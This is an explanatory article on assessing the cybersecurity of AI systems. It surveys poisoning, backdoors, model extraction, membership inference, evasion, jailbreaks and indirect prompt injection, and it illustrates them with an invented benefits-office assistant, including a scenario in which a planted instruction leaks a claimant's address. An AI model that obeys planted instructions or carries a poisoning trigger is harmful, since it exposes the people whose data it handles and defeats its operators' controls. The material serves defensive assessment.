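# Cybersecurity risk assessment and self-assessment for AI systems

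## What a security assessment of an AI system examines

A cybersecurity risk assessment of an AI system is an organised attempt to work out how someone could attack the system, how much harm an attack would do, and what the people responsible for the system should do about it. In a self-assessment, the organisation that builds or runs the system does this work without an outside examiner.

*Artificial intelligence (AI)*, an overview by France's national cybersecurity agency, ANSSI, divides the overlap between AI and cybersecurity into three parts: protecting AI systems from attack, using AI to defend networks, and coping with attackers who use AI. The assessments described here belong to the first part. They use a few terms from machine learning and a few from computer security.

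### Models, training and prompts

An AI system is built around a model, a mathematical function that turns an input (such as an email or an X-ray image) into an output (such as a label, a forecast or a paragraph of text). The function contains adjustable numbers called parameters, or weights. If x is the input, y the output and θ the parameters, the model computes y = f(x; θ).

Training is the search for good values of the parameters θ. A training algorithm runs the model on many examples, measures how far its outputs are from the desired ones, and adjusts the parameters slightly to reduce the error. It repeats these steps many times. Inference is the use of the trained model to compute y from a new x, with the parameters fixed.

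A simple junk-mail filter might hold one number for each word in the dictionary and add up the numbers for the words in a message. If the total passes a threshold, the message goes to the junk folder. Training, rather than a person, sets these numbers, or parameters, by raising them for words that turn up mostly in junk and lowering them for the others. A large language model also learns its parameters from examples, but it has billions of them, and it produces text by repeatedly predicting what comes next.

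A prompt is the input that directs a model's response. *Baseline Cyber Security Requirements for AI Models and Systems* (2025), a European standard from the European Telecommunications Standards Institute (ETSI), separately defines the system prompt as instructions, fixed in advance, that set the model's tone, rules or context. In a typical product, the surrounding software combines the system prompt, the user's question and any documents it has fetched into a single text, and the model processes all of it.

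All this makes a model harder to inspect than ordinary software. An assessor can read a programmer's rules, but a model's behaviour depends on its parameters, which come from training data that may be too large to check by hand. Bezombes, Brunessaux and Cadzow (2023), in *Cybersecurity of AI and Standardisation*, a study for the EU's cybersecurity agency ENISA, add that a machine-learning system will always make some mistakes, which they describe in terms of precision and recall. For the junk-mail filter, precision is the share of flagged messages that are junk, and recall is the share of all junk that the filter catches. No system reaches 100% on both, so its builders trade one against the other, and it is hard to predict where the errors will fall. An assessor therefore cannot tell from a wrong output alone whether somebody caused it.

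### Assets, threats, vulnerabilities and measures

An asset is anything whose loss, exposure or alteration would harm the organisation. A threat is a possible cause of such harm, a vulnerability is a weakness that lets a threat reach the asset, and a security measure (or control) makes the harm less likely or less severe.

Suppose a company sells access to its model through an application programming interface (API), which lets other programs send requests to the model. The model's parameters are an asset, and a competitor who wants a copy is a threat. An API that answers unlimited questions from anyone is a vulnerability, because an outsider with enough answers can train an imitation. A cap on the number of questions per account is a security measure. *AI Cyber Security Risk Assessment* (2026), which Ireland's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC-IE) wrote for public bodies, recommends such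 limits. The terms depend on one another, so the open API would matter much less if the company had already put the parameters online for free download.

Security specialists sort harm by the property that an asset loses:

- **Confidentiality** means that only authorised people can see the information. A Stanford University student broke it, as NCSC-IE recount, with a prompt that led Microsoft's Bing Chat to reveal its hidden instructions.
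- **Integrity** means that data and systems stay correct and free of unauthorised changes. In a fictional scenario from the same assessment, a disgruntled employee of an electricity grid operator alters past consumption figures. The forecasting system then produces misleading forecasts, and some areas run short of power.
- **Availability** means that the system works when people need it. A language model with no limit on requests can use up the computing capacity it runs on and leave everyone else waiting.

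When the UK's National Cyber Security Centre introduced joint international guidelines in 2023, it described the same three properties in plain terms, writing that providers who follow the guidelines will build systems that work as intended, are available when needed and do not reveal sensitive data to the wrong people. *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (NIST, NSA and CISA, 2026) notes that US federal law also bases its definition of a cybersecurity incident largely on these properties. It distinguishes such incidents, in which a system or its information is the target, from those in which an AI system itself takes unauthorised actions.

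There is some disagreement about what "cybersecurity" covers. Bezombes and colleagues describe a narrow sense, protection against attacks on confidentiality, integrity and availability, and a broad sense that adds qualities such as accuracy, human oversight and explainability. They adopt the narrow sense but also consider the broad one because the two overlap in practice. For example, a person who monitors a system for errors may also be the first to notice an attack.

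NCSC-IE's case studies show how easily the boundary between security failures and other failures can blur. In one, the American property marketplace Zillow closed its home-buying programme in 2021 after a pricing model overvalued houses in a fast-moving market, and reported losses of around $300 million. Nobody had attacked the model, so under a narrow definition of security this was a business failure and falls outside a security assessment. That distinction might matter little to a public body that lost money in the same way.

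### Why the whole system matters

An AI system is software that relies on a trained model, together with the data, tools, infrastructure and people around it. An assessment covers all of this. NCSC-IE sort the assets at risk into six groups, and the model appears as one item within one of them:

- data, including training data and logs
- the accounts and permissions that decide who can reach what
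- networks, servers and software, including the models themselves
- AI agents, which carry out tasks through other systems
- the working processes that depend on AI outputs
- outside suppliers

In 2024, attackers exploited flaws in Ray, an open-source framework that companies use to run AI workloads across many machines. They ran their own code on the computers and stole proprietary data, without needing a weakness in any model. According to ANSSI, AI systems have the vulnerabilities of every information system as well as some specific to AI. Examining the model alone would miss the general vulnerabilities, and an ordinary IT audit could miss those specific to AI.

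How much a weakness matters also depends on how and where the model is used. If a model that suggests wording for a newsletter produces a bad sentence, an editor deletes it. An equally bad output could do much more damage if the same model had a password to the payments system. ETSI therefore asks organisations to keep an inventory of their assets and the connections between them.

An inventory of AI systems can list only the systems its compilers know about. NCSC-IE surveyed Irish public bodies, and eleven of the twelve respondents were somewhat or very concerned about "shadow AI", meaning tools that staff use for work without approval. The sample is small, with twelve replies to seventy-seven invitations, and the figure measures concern rather than the number of tools in use. Still, an assessment that starts from the official list of systems may miss some of these tools.

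### The five lifecycle phases

Weaknesses can enter an AI system at any stage from planning to deletion, so assessors examine each stage in order. ETSI and NCSC-IE both divide the life cycle into five phases. The right-hand column gives some of the risks NCSC-IE lists for each phase.

| Phase | What happens | Examples of risk |
|---|---|---|
| Design | The organisation decides what the system is for, who answers for it and which products to buy | Nobody has considered who might attack the system; unclear responsibilities |
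| Development | Engineers collect data, build or adapt the model and test it | Unvetted outside components; corrupted training data; weak testing |
| Deployment | The organisation connects the system to its live infrastructure | Exposed interfaces; poor control over who can sign in |
| Maintenance | Staff monitor, update and repair the running system | Slow updates; no monitoring suited to AI |
| End of life | The organisation retires the system and disposes of its data | Forgotten copies of models, logs and datasets |

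Some documents divide the life of a system differently. *Guidelines for secure AI system development*, the 2023 joint guidelines, has four areas and ends with operation and maintenance. The international terminology standard ISO/IEC 22989 treats design and development as one stage. In practice, the difference matters mostly for the last row of the table. A retired model may still contain traces of confidential training data, and a plan that stops at maintenance leaves nobody clearly responsible for deleting it.

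The phases also repeat, because an assessment done at launch covers only the system as it was then. ETSI recommend that developers treat a major update as a new version of the model and test it again. NCSC-IE warn that new vulnerabilities can appear after deployment as models, data and patterns of use change.

### Who is responsible for what

ETSI assigns security duties to four main groups. A developer creates or adapts a model or system. A system operator, who may be a contractor working for a client, embeds it in an organisation's infrastructure or keeps it running. A data custodian controls permissions for the data the system uses and maintains that data's integrity. End-users are the employees and consumers who use the system.

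One organisation can hold several of these roles. A bank that trains its own fraud-detection model and installs it in its own branches is both a developer and a system operator. Several organisations can also hold the same role. For example, a model may draw on public databases, a supplier's collection and the operator's own records, each with a different custodian. A self-assessment therefore has to establish early which roles the organisation holds, because they determine which facts it can check itself and which it must ask a supplier to provide.

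ETSI adds a fifth group, affected entities, for individuals and technologies that need not interact with the system. As printed, the definition covers those "not directly affected" by AI systems or by decisions based on their outputs, which seems to exclude the people who are directly affected, whom a reader would expect it to include.

### Who issues guidance, and with what authority

National cybersecurity agencies write much of the guidance that an ordinary organisation will come across. Britain's NCSC is part of the intelligence agency GCHQ. France has ANSSI, Ireland has NCSC-IE and the United States has the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), while ENISA does similar work for the EU. Their guidance on AI is mostly advice. ENISA, for instance, offers the study by Bezombes and colleagues for information only.

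AI security institutes are newer government bodies that test advanced models. The American one is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). According to NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, the institute's tasks include evaluating models for national security risks and helping industry write voluntary standards. It works through voluntary agreements with developers, and those NIST announced in May 2026 allow it to examine models before their public release.

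The institute's name reflects Executive Order 14434 of 29 September 2026, which replaced "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence" in US federal usage. Agencies have been rewriting their pages to match, including NASA, whose introduction to the subject is now Friesen's *What is Super Intelligence?* (2024). Recent American documents therefore use "SI systems" to mean the same thing as "AI systems" in older ones.

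Standards bodies bring together companies, governments and experts to agree on technical requirements. ISO and IEC do this internationally, and CEN, CENELEC and ETSI do it for Europe. A standard is voluntary unless a contract or law gives it force. When ETSI adopted its standard on AI security, national standards bodies had until 30 September 2026 to publish or endorse it and withdraw any conflicting national standards. The deadline placed no duty on companies that build AI systems.

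The EU's AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to have an appropriate level of cybersecurity throughout their lifecycle. EU network security laws also apply when a system supports an essential service, and data protection laws apply when it handles personal data.

The current guidance developed over about three years. On 27 November 2023 the British and American agencies published their joint guidelines, endorsed by agencies from 18 countries in all, including Chile, Nigeria, Japan and Singapore, according to NCSC's *UK and US develop new global guidelines for AI security*. The EU adopted the AI Act in June 2024. Early in 2025 the UK issued a voluntary code of practice, accompanied by the UK government's *Implementation Guide for the AI Cyber Security Code of Practice*, and in February ANSSI and partner agencies released a joint risk analysis. ETSI published its requirements as a technical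 specification that April and as a full European standard in December. That month, Megas, Cuthill and colleagues (2025) published a preliminary draft applying NIST's general cybersecurity framework to AI. Comments closed on 30 January 2026, and NIST was still reviewing them in November 2026, according to the project page for its *Cyber SI Profile*. NCSC-IE's assessment also appeared in 2026. In October 2026 NIST, NSA and CISA issued voluntary practices for incidents during the training and evaluation of AI agents. On 2 November, NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026) announced a report on managing AI incidents, including attacks on AI systems.

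### An invented example: the benefits-office assistant

The fictional office described here reappears in later sections. Its setting is fairly ordinary, since seven of the twelve respondents to NCSC-IE's survey worked in organisations that already gave some or all staff access to cloud-based language models.

A town's benefits office receives several hundred emails a day from people who claim housing or disability support. They write to a shared mailbox and often attach payslips, tenancy agreements or medical letters. The office uses an assistant that prepares a reply to each message in these steps:

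1. A program on the office's own server collects the new email, converts the attachments to text and looks for a name and a case number.
2. The program searches the case database and retrieves the matching file. It signs in with a service account, which belongs to a program and not to a person. This account can read every case file in the office but cannot change any.
3. From a separate document store, the program fetches the benefit rules that seem relevant.
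4. It joins the system prompt, the email, the attachments, the case file and the rules into one prompt.
5. It sends the prompt over the internet to a large language model that an outside company hosts. A secret key identifies the office to the company's API.
6. The model returns a draft reply, which appears on a caseworker's screen next to the original email.
7. The caseworker edits the draft and sends it, or discards it. The assistant has no means of sending email itself.

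A log on the office's server keeps each prompt, draft and final reply for twelve months. The office does not have a copy of the model's parameters, and the outside company occasionally replaces the model with a newer version.

In ETSI's terms, the model company and the contractor who wrote the program and the system prompt are both developers. The contractor also maintains the assistant, which makes it a system operator as well. The office is also a system operator, and it is the custodian of the case files. Caseworkers are the end-users. The claimants are harder to classify because they never use the assistant, and many may not know it exists, but their emails go into its prompts and their case files supply much of the rest of the prompt content.

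## The main kinds of attack on AI systems

Someone who wants to defeat a junk-mail filter can corrupt the examples it learns from, or reword a message until the filter lets it through. A competitor might prefer to copy the filter, or to find out whose emails its makers used to train it. National cybersecurity agencies sort such attacks into three groups. ANSSI's *Building trust in AI through a cyber risk-based approach* (2025), the joint risk analysis that agencies from eighteen other countries co-signed, defines them as follows:

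- Poisoning alters training data or model parameters. It changes the system's response either to all inputs or to one that the attacker has specially prepared.
- Extraction recovers confidential data, such as parameters, configuration or training data, from a system after training.
- Evasion alters input data in order to change how the system works.

### The NIST taxonomy

*Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), written for NIST, classifies attacks in more detail. It first divides them by the type of system attacked. Predictive AI produces labels or forecasts, as the junk-mail filter does, while generative AI produces content such as text or images. The report then classifies attacks by the stage at which they happen, what the attacker wants and can control, and how much the attacker knows.

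Attackers' goals largely correspond to the three security properties of availability, integrity and confidentiality. The taxonomy's term for confidentiality is "privacy", which covers a company's secret parameters as well as personal data. Generative AI adds a fourth goal, misuse, which means getting a system to produce content its owner has tried to block.

The attacker's control is probably the most useful of these headings for an assessor, who can compare it with the design of a real system. Planting a backdoor in a classifier normally requires control over some training data and some later inputs. Finding out whether a particular record was in the training data may require only permission to send queries. The attacker may know everything about the model's workings (a white-box attack), almost nothing (a black-box attack), or something in between.

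The two schemes match roughly as follows.

| ANSSI and partners | Vassilev and colleagues, predictive AI | Vassilev and colleagues, generative AI |
|---|---|---|
| Poisoning | Data poisoning; model poisoning | Data poisoning; model poisoning |
| Extraction | Model extraction; data reconstruction; membership inference; property inference | Model extraction; training data extraction; prompt extraction; membership inference |
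| Evasion | Evasion | No category of this name; the nearest are direct prompting attacks and indirect prompt injection |
| No clear match | Energy-latency attacks, which slow a system down or drive up its power use | Prompts that set off long, pointless computation |

Prompt injection fits least well into the three groups of attacks that ANSSI and its partners use. They leave it out of the groups but mention its indirect form in a scenario where an attacker moves between connected systems. Their definition of evasion is broad enough to include it, since the attacker alters an input, but an organisation that copies the three headings into a checklist could still overlook it.

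### Data poisoning and model poisoning

Training uses a set of examples to produce a model's parameters. In data poisoning, the attacker adds or alters examples, so the same training procedure produces different parameters. In model poisoning, the attacker changes the parameters directly. For example, a supplier might offer a pre-trained model with altered parameters. In federated learning, where many participants train a shared model by sending in parameter updates, one participant might send a harmful update. Checking the training data would not reveal either of these model poisoning attacks.

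Poisoning can damage a model broadly or narrowly. Vassilev and colleagues describe an early attack on spam filters in which the attacker's junk messages contained long runs of words from legitimate email. A filter that keeps a spam score for each word will raise the scores of innocent words when it trains on these messages. It then blocks genuine mail, and its owner may have to switch it off. Such broad damage is usually easy to spot because the filter's measured accuracy drops.

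A backdoor is much harder to find. The model behaves normally until its input contains a trigger, such as a certain phrase or a small patch in an image, and then gives the output the attacker chose. Ordinary tests almost never include the trigger, so the model passes them. Targeted poisoning is similar but needs no trigger. It changes the model's answer for a few inputs the attacker picked in advance.

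The benefits office introduced earlier does not train a model, so data poisoning could reach it only through the outside company. Someone could still alter the store of benefit rules that the assistant consults. Vassilev and colleagues call this "knowledge base poisoning" but list it under indirect prompt injection. It falls outside the agencies' definition of poisoning because it changes neither training data nor parameters. The distinction affects repair because the office can restore the correct document in minutes, whereas a poisoned model may need to be retrained or replaced.

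### How much effort poisoning takes

ANSSI and its partners write that corrupting a training database "requires significant effort from the attacker", because developers' practices tend to make models more resilient. Vassilev and colleagues also consider poisoning difficult in practice because the attacker needs some control over the training process, but they list a few documented cases.

Eight months after the joint analysis, researchers from the AI company Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute published evidence that attackers need to poison less training data than people had assumed. Earlier experiments assumed that the attacker controlled a fixed percentage of the training data, such as 0.1%. For a model trained on 260 billion tokens (words or pieces of words), that is 260 million tokens, or roughly 155,000 documents of the length used in the new study.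 On that assumption, larger models would be harder to poison.

Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, tested a fixed number of poisoned documents instead. They trained 72 language models from scratch, in four sizes from 600 million to 13 billion parameters. Thirty-six received about twenty tokens of training text per parameter, so the larger models in this group saw far more clean text. The other 36, all in the two smallest sizes, received half or twice that amount, to test whether the quantity of clean text mattered when model size stayed the same. The researchers scattered 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents at random through the training data to teach each model to produce gibberish after a trigger phrase.

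To measure the effect, the researchers had each model continue 300 pieces of text with and without the trigger. They compared the results' perplexity, which measures how improbable a text is. A rise of more than 50 meant the writing had visibly broken down.

The attack failed with 100 poisoned documents but succeeded with 250 at every model size, raising perplexity by more than 200. Those 250 documents made up 0.0035% of the training tokens for the smallest model and 0.00016% for the largest, which had trained on more than twenty times as much clean text. In fine-tuning, where developers train an existing model further on a smaller set of examples, the attacker also needed about the same number of poisoned examples when the clean ones increased from 1,000 to 100,000.

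The study has several limits. Gibberish is a fairly harmless result, and more complex behaviour might take more documents. The largest model tested was small compared with the leading commercial ones. Souly and colleagues did not test whether the pretraining backdoors would survive post-training, the later training that turns a raw model into a usable assistant. In a separate experiment, further training on clean text slowly weakened a backdoor that switched a model from English to German.

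Anthropic adds, in its own account of the work, that an attacker's main difficulty is getting any chosen text into a developer's training data, rather than the number of documents required. An attacker who was sure of placing one web page could make that page longer. The company considers poisoning somewhat favourable to defenders, because the attacker must commit to the poisoned text first and defenders can then inspect both the data and the model.

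Later experiments have begun to show whether backdoors survive post-training. Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, trained models of up to 4 billion parameters on partly poisoned text, then turned them into agents using only clean data. The backdoor, which made the agent run a command chosen by the attacker, survived every later stage. It worked more often in larger models, and tests of general ability did not reveal it.

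Their main experiments used 100 million poisoned tokens (0.1% of 100 billion), far more than the roughly 420,000 in the 250-document study. However, the largest model still sometimes responded to the trigger when the researchers cut the share to one token in 200,000, or about 500,000 tokens, which is close to the amount in that study.

*Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training* (2026) reports that clean preference training, in which a model learns from pairs of better and worse answers, deactivated a backdoor planted during earlier fine-tuning. Hu and colleagues found that the same type of training left their backdoor almost unchanged. The experiments differ in when the backdoor was planted and what it did, so the results do not directly conflict. Together, they mean an assessor cannot assume that clean training either removes a backdoor or leaves it working.

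The agencies' claim therefore depends on where the training data comes from. It remains reasonable for a hospital's own image database, where an attacker must first get past access controls. For models trained on text from the open web, writing enough poisoned material takes little effort, but the material must then be collected and get past the filters, and its effect must survive post-training. Few people outside the developer can check how hard those steps are for a current commercial model.

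### Model extraction, model inversion and membership inference

Extraction attacks differ in what the attacker learns. A model extraction attack targets the model itself. The attacker may train an imitation on the model's answers, as the competitor in the earlier API example could, or try to work out the model's parameters. Each answer from a very simple model can act as an equation in its unknown parameters, so enough answers reveal them all. According to Vassilev and colleagues, complex models cannot be copied exactly, but an attacker may be satisfied with a model that performs about as well. Researchers have also recovered one layer of the parameters of commercial language models through their public interfaces. A copy also lets the attacker prepare other attacks in private.

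Model inversion targets the training data. The attacker uses the model's responses to build a typical example of a category. If each category in a face-recognition model is one person, the result may be an image that resembles that person but is not a photograph from the training set. Data reconstruction in the stricter sense recovers actual training records. Generative models sometimes make this easier because they can memorise passages and repeat them word for word when given the opening words.

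Membership inference determines whether a particular record was in a model's training data. If a hospital trained the model only on patients with a rare disease, confirming that someone's record was included reveals their diagnosis. The attack fits the agencies' definition of extraction only loosely, because the attacker usually has the record already and learns one new fact about it.

The attack works because training reduces a model's error on the examples it has seen. In the simplest version, the attacker measures the model's error on the record and guesses "member" if it falls below a threshold. Researchers often score such attacks by their advantage:

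advantage = true-positive rate − false-positive rate

The true-positive rate is the share of members that the attack correctly identifies, and the false-positive rate is the share of non-members that it wrongly calls members. Suppose an attacker tests 1,000 members and 1,000 non-members and answers "member" for 600 of the first group and 450 of the second. The advantage is 0.60 − 0.45 = 0.15. Random guessing scores 0 and a perfect attack scores 1.

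An attack with a low advantage can still cause serious leaks. For example, an attack might answer "member" for 1,000 of 100,000 members and for only one of 100,000 non-members. Its advantage is about 0.01, which looks negligible, but 1,000 of its 1,001 "member" answers are right. An assessor who looks only at the average would miss the 1,000 people whose records the attack exposed.

Differential privacy, a method that adds a measured amount of noise during training, limits the advantage. In its basic form it has one setting, ε, and a smaller ε means stronger protection. Adding or removing one record can change the probability of any result by a factor of at most e^ε, so the advantage cannot exceed (e^ε − 1)/(e^ε + 1), which is about 0.46 when ε is 1.

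Organisations often choose much larger values of ε to keep their results accurate. Vassilev and colleagues cite the 2020 US census, which used ε = 19.61. At that value, the formula's ceiling is so close to 1 that it rules out almost nothing. Real attacks may be far less successful than the ceiling allows, so the taxonomy recommends also testing a system with actual attacks. Differential privacy also does nothing to stop model extraction, because it protects the data and not the model.

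### Evasion and the smallest change

An evasion attack leaves the model alone and changes what goes into it. Researchers usually state the attacker's task as a search for the smallest change that works:

minimise ‖δ‖ subject to f(x + δ; θ) = t

Here x is the original input, δ is the change, ‖δ‖ is its size and t is the output the attacker wants. If any wrong answer will do, the condition becomes f(x + δ; θ) ≠ f(x; θ).

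A linear model shows why a tiny change can be enough to flip a decision. Suppose a filter measures 1,000 features of an input, multiplies each by a weight of 0.1, adds the results together with a constant, and blocks the input if the total is above zero. An input that scores 5 is blocked. If the attacker lowers every feature by slightly more than 0.05, the score falls by slightly more than 1,000 × 0.1 × 0.05 = 5, and the filter lets the input through.

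In general, the change needed in each feature is the score divided by the sum of the absolute values of the weights. To fool a filter with only ten such features, an attacker would have to change each one by more than 5. An image has thousands or millions of features, one or more for each pixel, so an attacker can make the change to each one too small for a person to notice.

The answer also depends on how one measures the size of a change. If the attacker can alter only one of the 1,000 features, that feature has to move by more than 50. Researchers therefore specify whether they limit the largest change to any one feature, the number of features changed, or the overall distance. A model that resists one kind of change may not resist another.

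Neural networks are not linear, but a linear formula approximates them for small changes to the input, so a white-box attacker can use similar arithmetic to choose how to alter the input. Keeping the model secret offers limited protection. Vassilev and colleagues report that recent black-box methods typically succeed with fewer than 1,000 queries, and that changes designed to fool one model often fool another. Developers can train a model on altered examples with the correct labels, which makes it more resistant but usually less accurate on ordinary inputs.

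Researchers look for the smallest change partly by convention. Text can't be changed by a small numerical amount such as 0.05, and an altered sentence has to keep its meaning to be useful. Real attackers also may not care how small the change is. Researchers found that evasions of one commercial detector of fraudulent web pages relied on simple techniques such as cropping and blurring.

### Evasion, jailbreaking and prompt injection

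These three terms overlap in everyday use because each involves a misleading input. The attacks differ most clearly in who supplies the input and what the attacker is trying to get around. The benefits office gives an example of each.

**Example – three misleading inputs**

In an evasion attack, someone alters the input to an AI system so that the system works as usual but produces the wrong output. For example, a claimant might alter the scan of a payslip so that the text-conversion program reads a lower wage, although a person would read the correct one.

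In a jailbreak, the attacker is the system's own user, who gets the model to produce content that the model company has trained it to refuse. For example, a caseworker might keep rephrasing a request until the assistant complies.

Another claimant attaches a letter containing an instruction telling the model to recommend approval. The caseworker does not notice the instruction and asks the model for an ordinary draft. This is indirect prompt injection, in which the attacker is a third party who deceives the user, here the caseworker, among others.

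Prompt injection can also be direct, when users type instructions meant to override the system prompt. Vassilev and colleagues define both forms by the same weakness, which is that the application combines untrusted text with a prompt written by someone with more authority. A jailbreak does not need that weakness, since it can work on a model with no system prompt. An attack can combine the two, as when an attacker plants a document that uses jailbreaking techniques to make its instructions more effective.

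Because the assistant cannot send email, a planted instruction could distort a draft but could not forward a case file by itself.

### Whether prompt injection can ever be removed

David C, a technical director at Britain's NCSC, argued in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* in December 2025 that prompt injection may never be fully preventable. In an SQL injection attack, someone types part of a command in SQL, a language for querying databases, into a web form's name field, for example, and a badly written website runs it.

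The argument has four steps:

1. SQL injection has a reliable cure because a database handles commands and data differently. With a technique called parameterised queries, the programmer fixes the command in advance, and the database never treats the visitor's text as part of it.
2. A language model has no such division. It receives one sequence of text and predicts what comes next, whoever wrote each part.
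3. Current defences try to add the division from outside, by training the model to favour certain instructions or by marking some text as data. They make attacks less likely to succeed, but the model has no rule that it must obey.
4. Blocking known attack phrases cannot close the gap, because there are endless ways to rephrase an instruction.

David C concludes that organisations should treat prompt injection as a residual risk and limit the damage it can do. He prefers to compare it to a "confused deputy", a program with special access that an outsider tricks into acting on their behalf. Programmers can usually fix an ordinary confused deputy, but he considers language models "inherently confusable". If an organisation cannot tolerate the remaining risk, it may need to avoid using a language model for the task.

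NIST's taxonomy also compares prompt injection with SQL injection and traces both to the mixing of data and instructions. The NCSC author agrees about the cause but objects that the comparison leads experienced web developers to expect a fix as complete as the one for SQL injection.

The weakest link is the move from the second step to the conclusion. A model might have no built-in division and still learn one so well that attacks almost never succeed. Pant, Lohani and Kumar (2026), in *On the Inseparability of Instructions and Data in Shared-Embedding Sequence Models*, try to close this gap with mathematics. They consider an ideal observer who sees only the model's internal representation of a piece of text and has to guess whether it came from a trusted source. If both sources are equally likely, the observer's lowest possible error rate is

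P = ½ (1 − TV)

where TV, the total variation distance, measures how different the two sets of representations are. It is 0 if they are identical and 1 if they never overlap. A TV of 0.98 would leave an error rate of 1%, and only complete separation would bring it to zero. Words such as "the" and "you" enter a model in the same form whether they come from a system prompt or a stranger's email, so at the point of entry the overlap is certain.

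Deeper inside the model, each word's representation also reflects the surrounding text, and Pant and colleagues assume, without proving it, that some overlap remains there. Their security property is also narrow. It requires only that decisions about tools and refusals stay the same when someone disguises or re-encodes a text without changing its meaning, so a model that obeyed every planted instruction, however worded, would satisfy it. The result supports the NCSC's view that no guarantee is possible for models of this design, but it gives no estimate of how often a well-defended model would fail.

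Defences mainly try to create the missing division between instructions and data. The simplest method, called spotlighting, marks or transforms outside text so that the model can distinguish it. *Intent-Aware Protection for AI Agents* (2026) groups spotlighting with several methods that rely on training. StruQ, one of these, puts instructions and data into separate channels and trains the model to follow only the instruction channel. Others train a model to rank instructions by the authority of their source, or to prefer the authorised task when an injected one competes with it.

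Training seems to give better separation than marking alone. *ResumeShield* (2026), on the screening of job applications, describes fine-tuning as the strongest available evidence that separate channels work, but notes that somebody has to be able to train the model. *Prompt Control-Flow Integrity* (2026) makes the same point about models that customers can reach only through an API. The benefits office has only this kind of access, so it can mark each attachment as data but depends on the model company for any separation that requires training.

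Other researchers want to change the model's internal structure, which would undercut the second step of the NCSC argument. Some designs attach a privilege level to each piece of text inside the model, and *Heads of Security* (2026) uses learned gates on attention, the mechanism that combines information from different parts of a text. Whether the mathematical limit applies to such designs depends on how strictly they separate trusted from untrusted text. Pant and colleagues exclude from their theorem any system with fully separate processing, hard barriers between the two kinds of text, or an outside program that makes the security decisions, but not systems that rely on soft markers the model learns to follow.

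*A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (2026) takes a similar position from an engineering perspective. It says delimiters, role labels and written warnings are useful but do not form a hard security boundary, and it lists stronger separation as future research.

Attack detectors can also flag harmless text. A claimant might innocently write "please ignore my previous letter", and a crude filter could delay that person's claim. Researchers have built test sets of harmless prompts containing suspicious words to measure how often detectors make this mistake.

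The NCSC advice is sound for now for products that feed everything to the model as one text. The case for "never" is weaker because it depends on model designs staying as they are. An organisation buying a system today can ask the supplier which separation methods it uses, and should be wary of any claim that these methods stop prompt injection completely. It can also give the model no more access than it would give the author of the untrusted text. David C recommends this rule, which does not depend on the model recognising an attack.

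### Telling an attack from a malfunction

An attack requires someone who interferes on purpose. Vassilev and colleagues leave inaccuracy and other design flaws out of their taxonomy when no adversary is involved. However, attacks and unintended failures can have identical symptoms. For example, a spam filter that starts blocking genuine messages may have been trained on poisoned examples, or its users may have begun writing about new subjects.

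Logs, inputs and stored documents are often more useful than the wrong output itself for telling an attack from an ordinary error. Suppose the benefits assistant drafts a letter with the wrong rent limit. The office can recover the full prompt from its log and run it again without the claimant's attachment. If the mistake disappears and the attachment contains instructions addressed to the model, an attack is likely. If the store of benefit rules holds last year's figure, the office should first find out whether someone changed the document without permission or staff forgot to update it.

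A suspected backdoor may leave no such evidence. Vassilev and colleagues cite research showing that, without further assumptions about the attack, a backdoor looks the same as a pattern that occurs naturally in the training data. An investigator would then need records of where the data came from and who could change it.

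## Attack scenarios in national and joint assessments

An attack scenario describes how a technique, such as evasion or indirect prompt injection, could be used against a particular organisation. It specifies who attacks, by what path, which asset they reach and what harm follows. Assessors need these details because the harm from the same technique can range from minor to disastrous, depending on the organisation.

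The manager of the fictional benefits office would learn very little from the term "indirect prompt injection". In one possible scenario, a man wants to find his former partner, who has moved away and claims housing support. He emails the shared mailbox in her name and gives her case number, which he remembers from an old letter. His attachment contains an instruction for the model to confirm the address on file. The program retrieves her case file, the model puts her new address into the draft reply, and a busy caseworker sends it to him.

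The office could stop this attack at several points. The program could compare the sender's email address with the one on file before it retrieves anything, or leave home addresses out of the prompt. The caseworker could double-check any draft that contains an address. The man might also succeed without planting an instruction, by asking which address the office holds, so a defence aimed only at prompt injection would not stop him.

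### The joint analysis of February 2025

France hosted an international AI summit in Paris from 6 to 11 February 2025. ANSSI, which had worked on cybersecurity for the summit's "trustworthy AI" strand, presented the joint risk analysis on 7 February at scientific meetings run by the Institut Polytechnique de Paris. According to ANSSI's *Sommet pour l'action sur l'intelligence artificielle* (2025), the analysis followed consultations with public and private organisations experienced in AI. On 11 February, the agency held a crisis exercise in which nearly 250 AI and cybersecurity specialists responded to a simulated attack on an AI system and its supply chain.

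Nineteen bodies from eighteen other countries co-signed the analysis, including both the intelligence service and the cybersecurity centre of the Netherlands. Fourteen of the countries are European, and the others are Canada, India, Singapore and South Korea. No US agency signed. Five French public institutions, including the data protection authority CNIL, also signed.

The signatories looked only at AI systems as targets and left out AI as a tool for attackers or defenders. They wanted a broad overview of risks to whole systems rather than an exhaustive list of vulnerabilities.

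ANSSI and its partners describe the AI supply chain, meaning the outside sources on which a system depends, as resting on three pillars:

- computing capacity
- AI models and software libraries
- data

Different companies may be responsible for each pillar, and some are much more careful about security than others. For the benefits office, the first pillar includes the data centre where the outside company runs its model. The second includes the model itself and any ready-made software the contractor used to convert attachments to text. The third includes the case files, the benefit rules and whatever text the model company used for training. The office can inspect its own files and rules, but it has to ask others about the rest.

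### Five scenarios, mostly familiar

The joint analysis contains five main scenarios. The right-hand column compares each with the risks of an ordinary IT system.

| Scenario | What happens | Would an ordinary IT system face it? |
|---|---|---|
| Compromised hosting infrastructure | Attackers get into the servers or administration tools behind the AI system | Yes |
| Supply-chain attack | Attackers exploit a weakness at a supplier, such as the maker of a software library or a pre-trained model | Yes, apart from the pre-trained models |
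| Spread through interconnections | Attackers use the AI system's links to reach other systems | Yes, but indirect prompt injection is a new way to do it |
| Human and organisational failure | Staff trust the system too much, use unapproved tools or lose the ability to work without it | Largely |
| Malfunctioning responses | Attackers corrupt a training database, and the finished model gives wrong answers | No |

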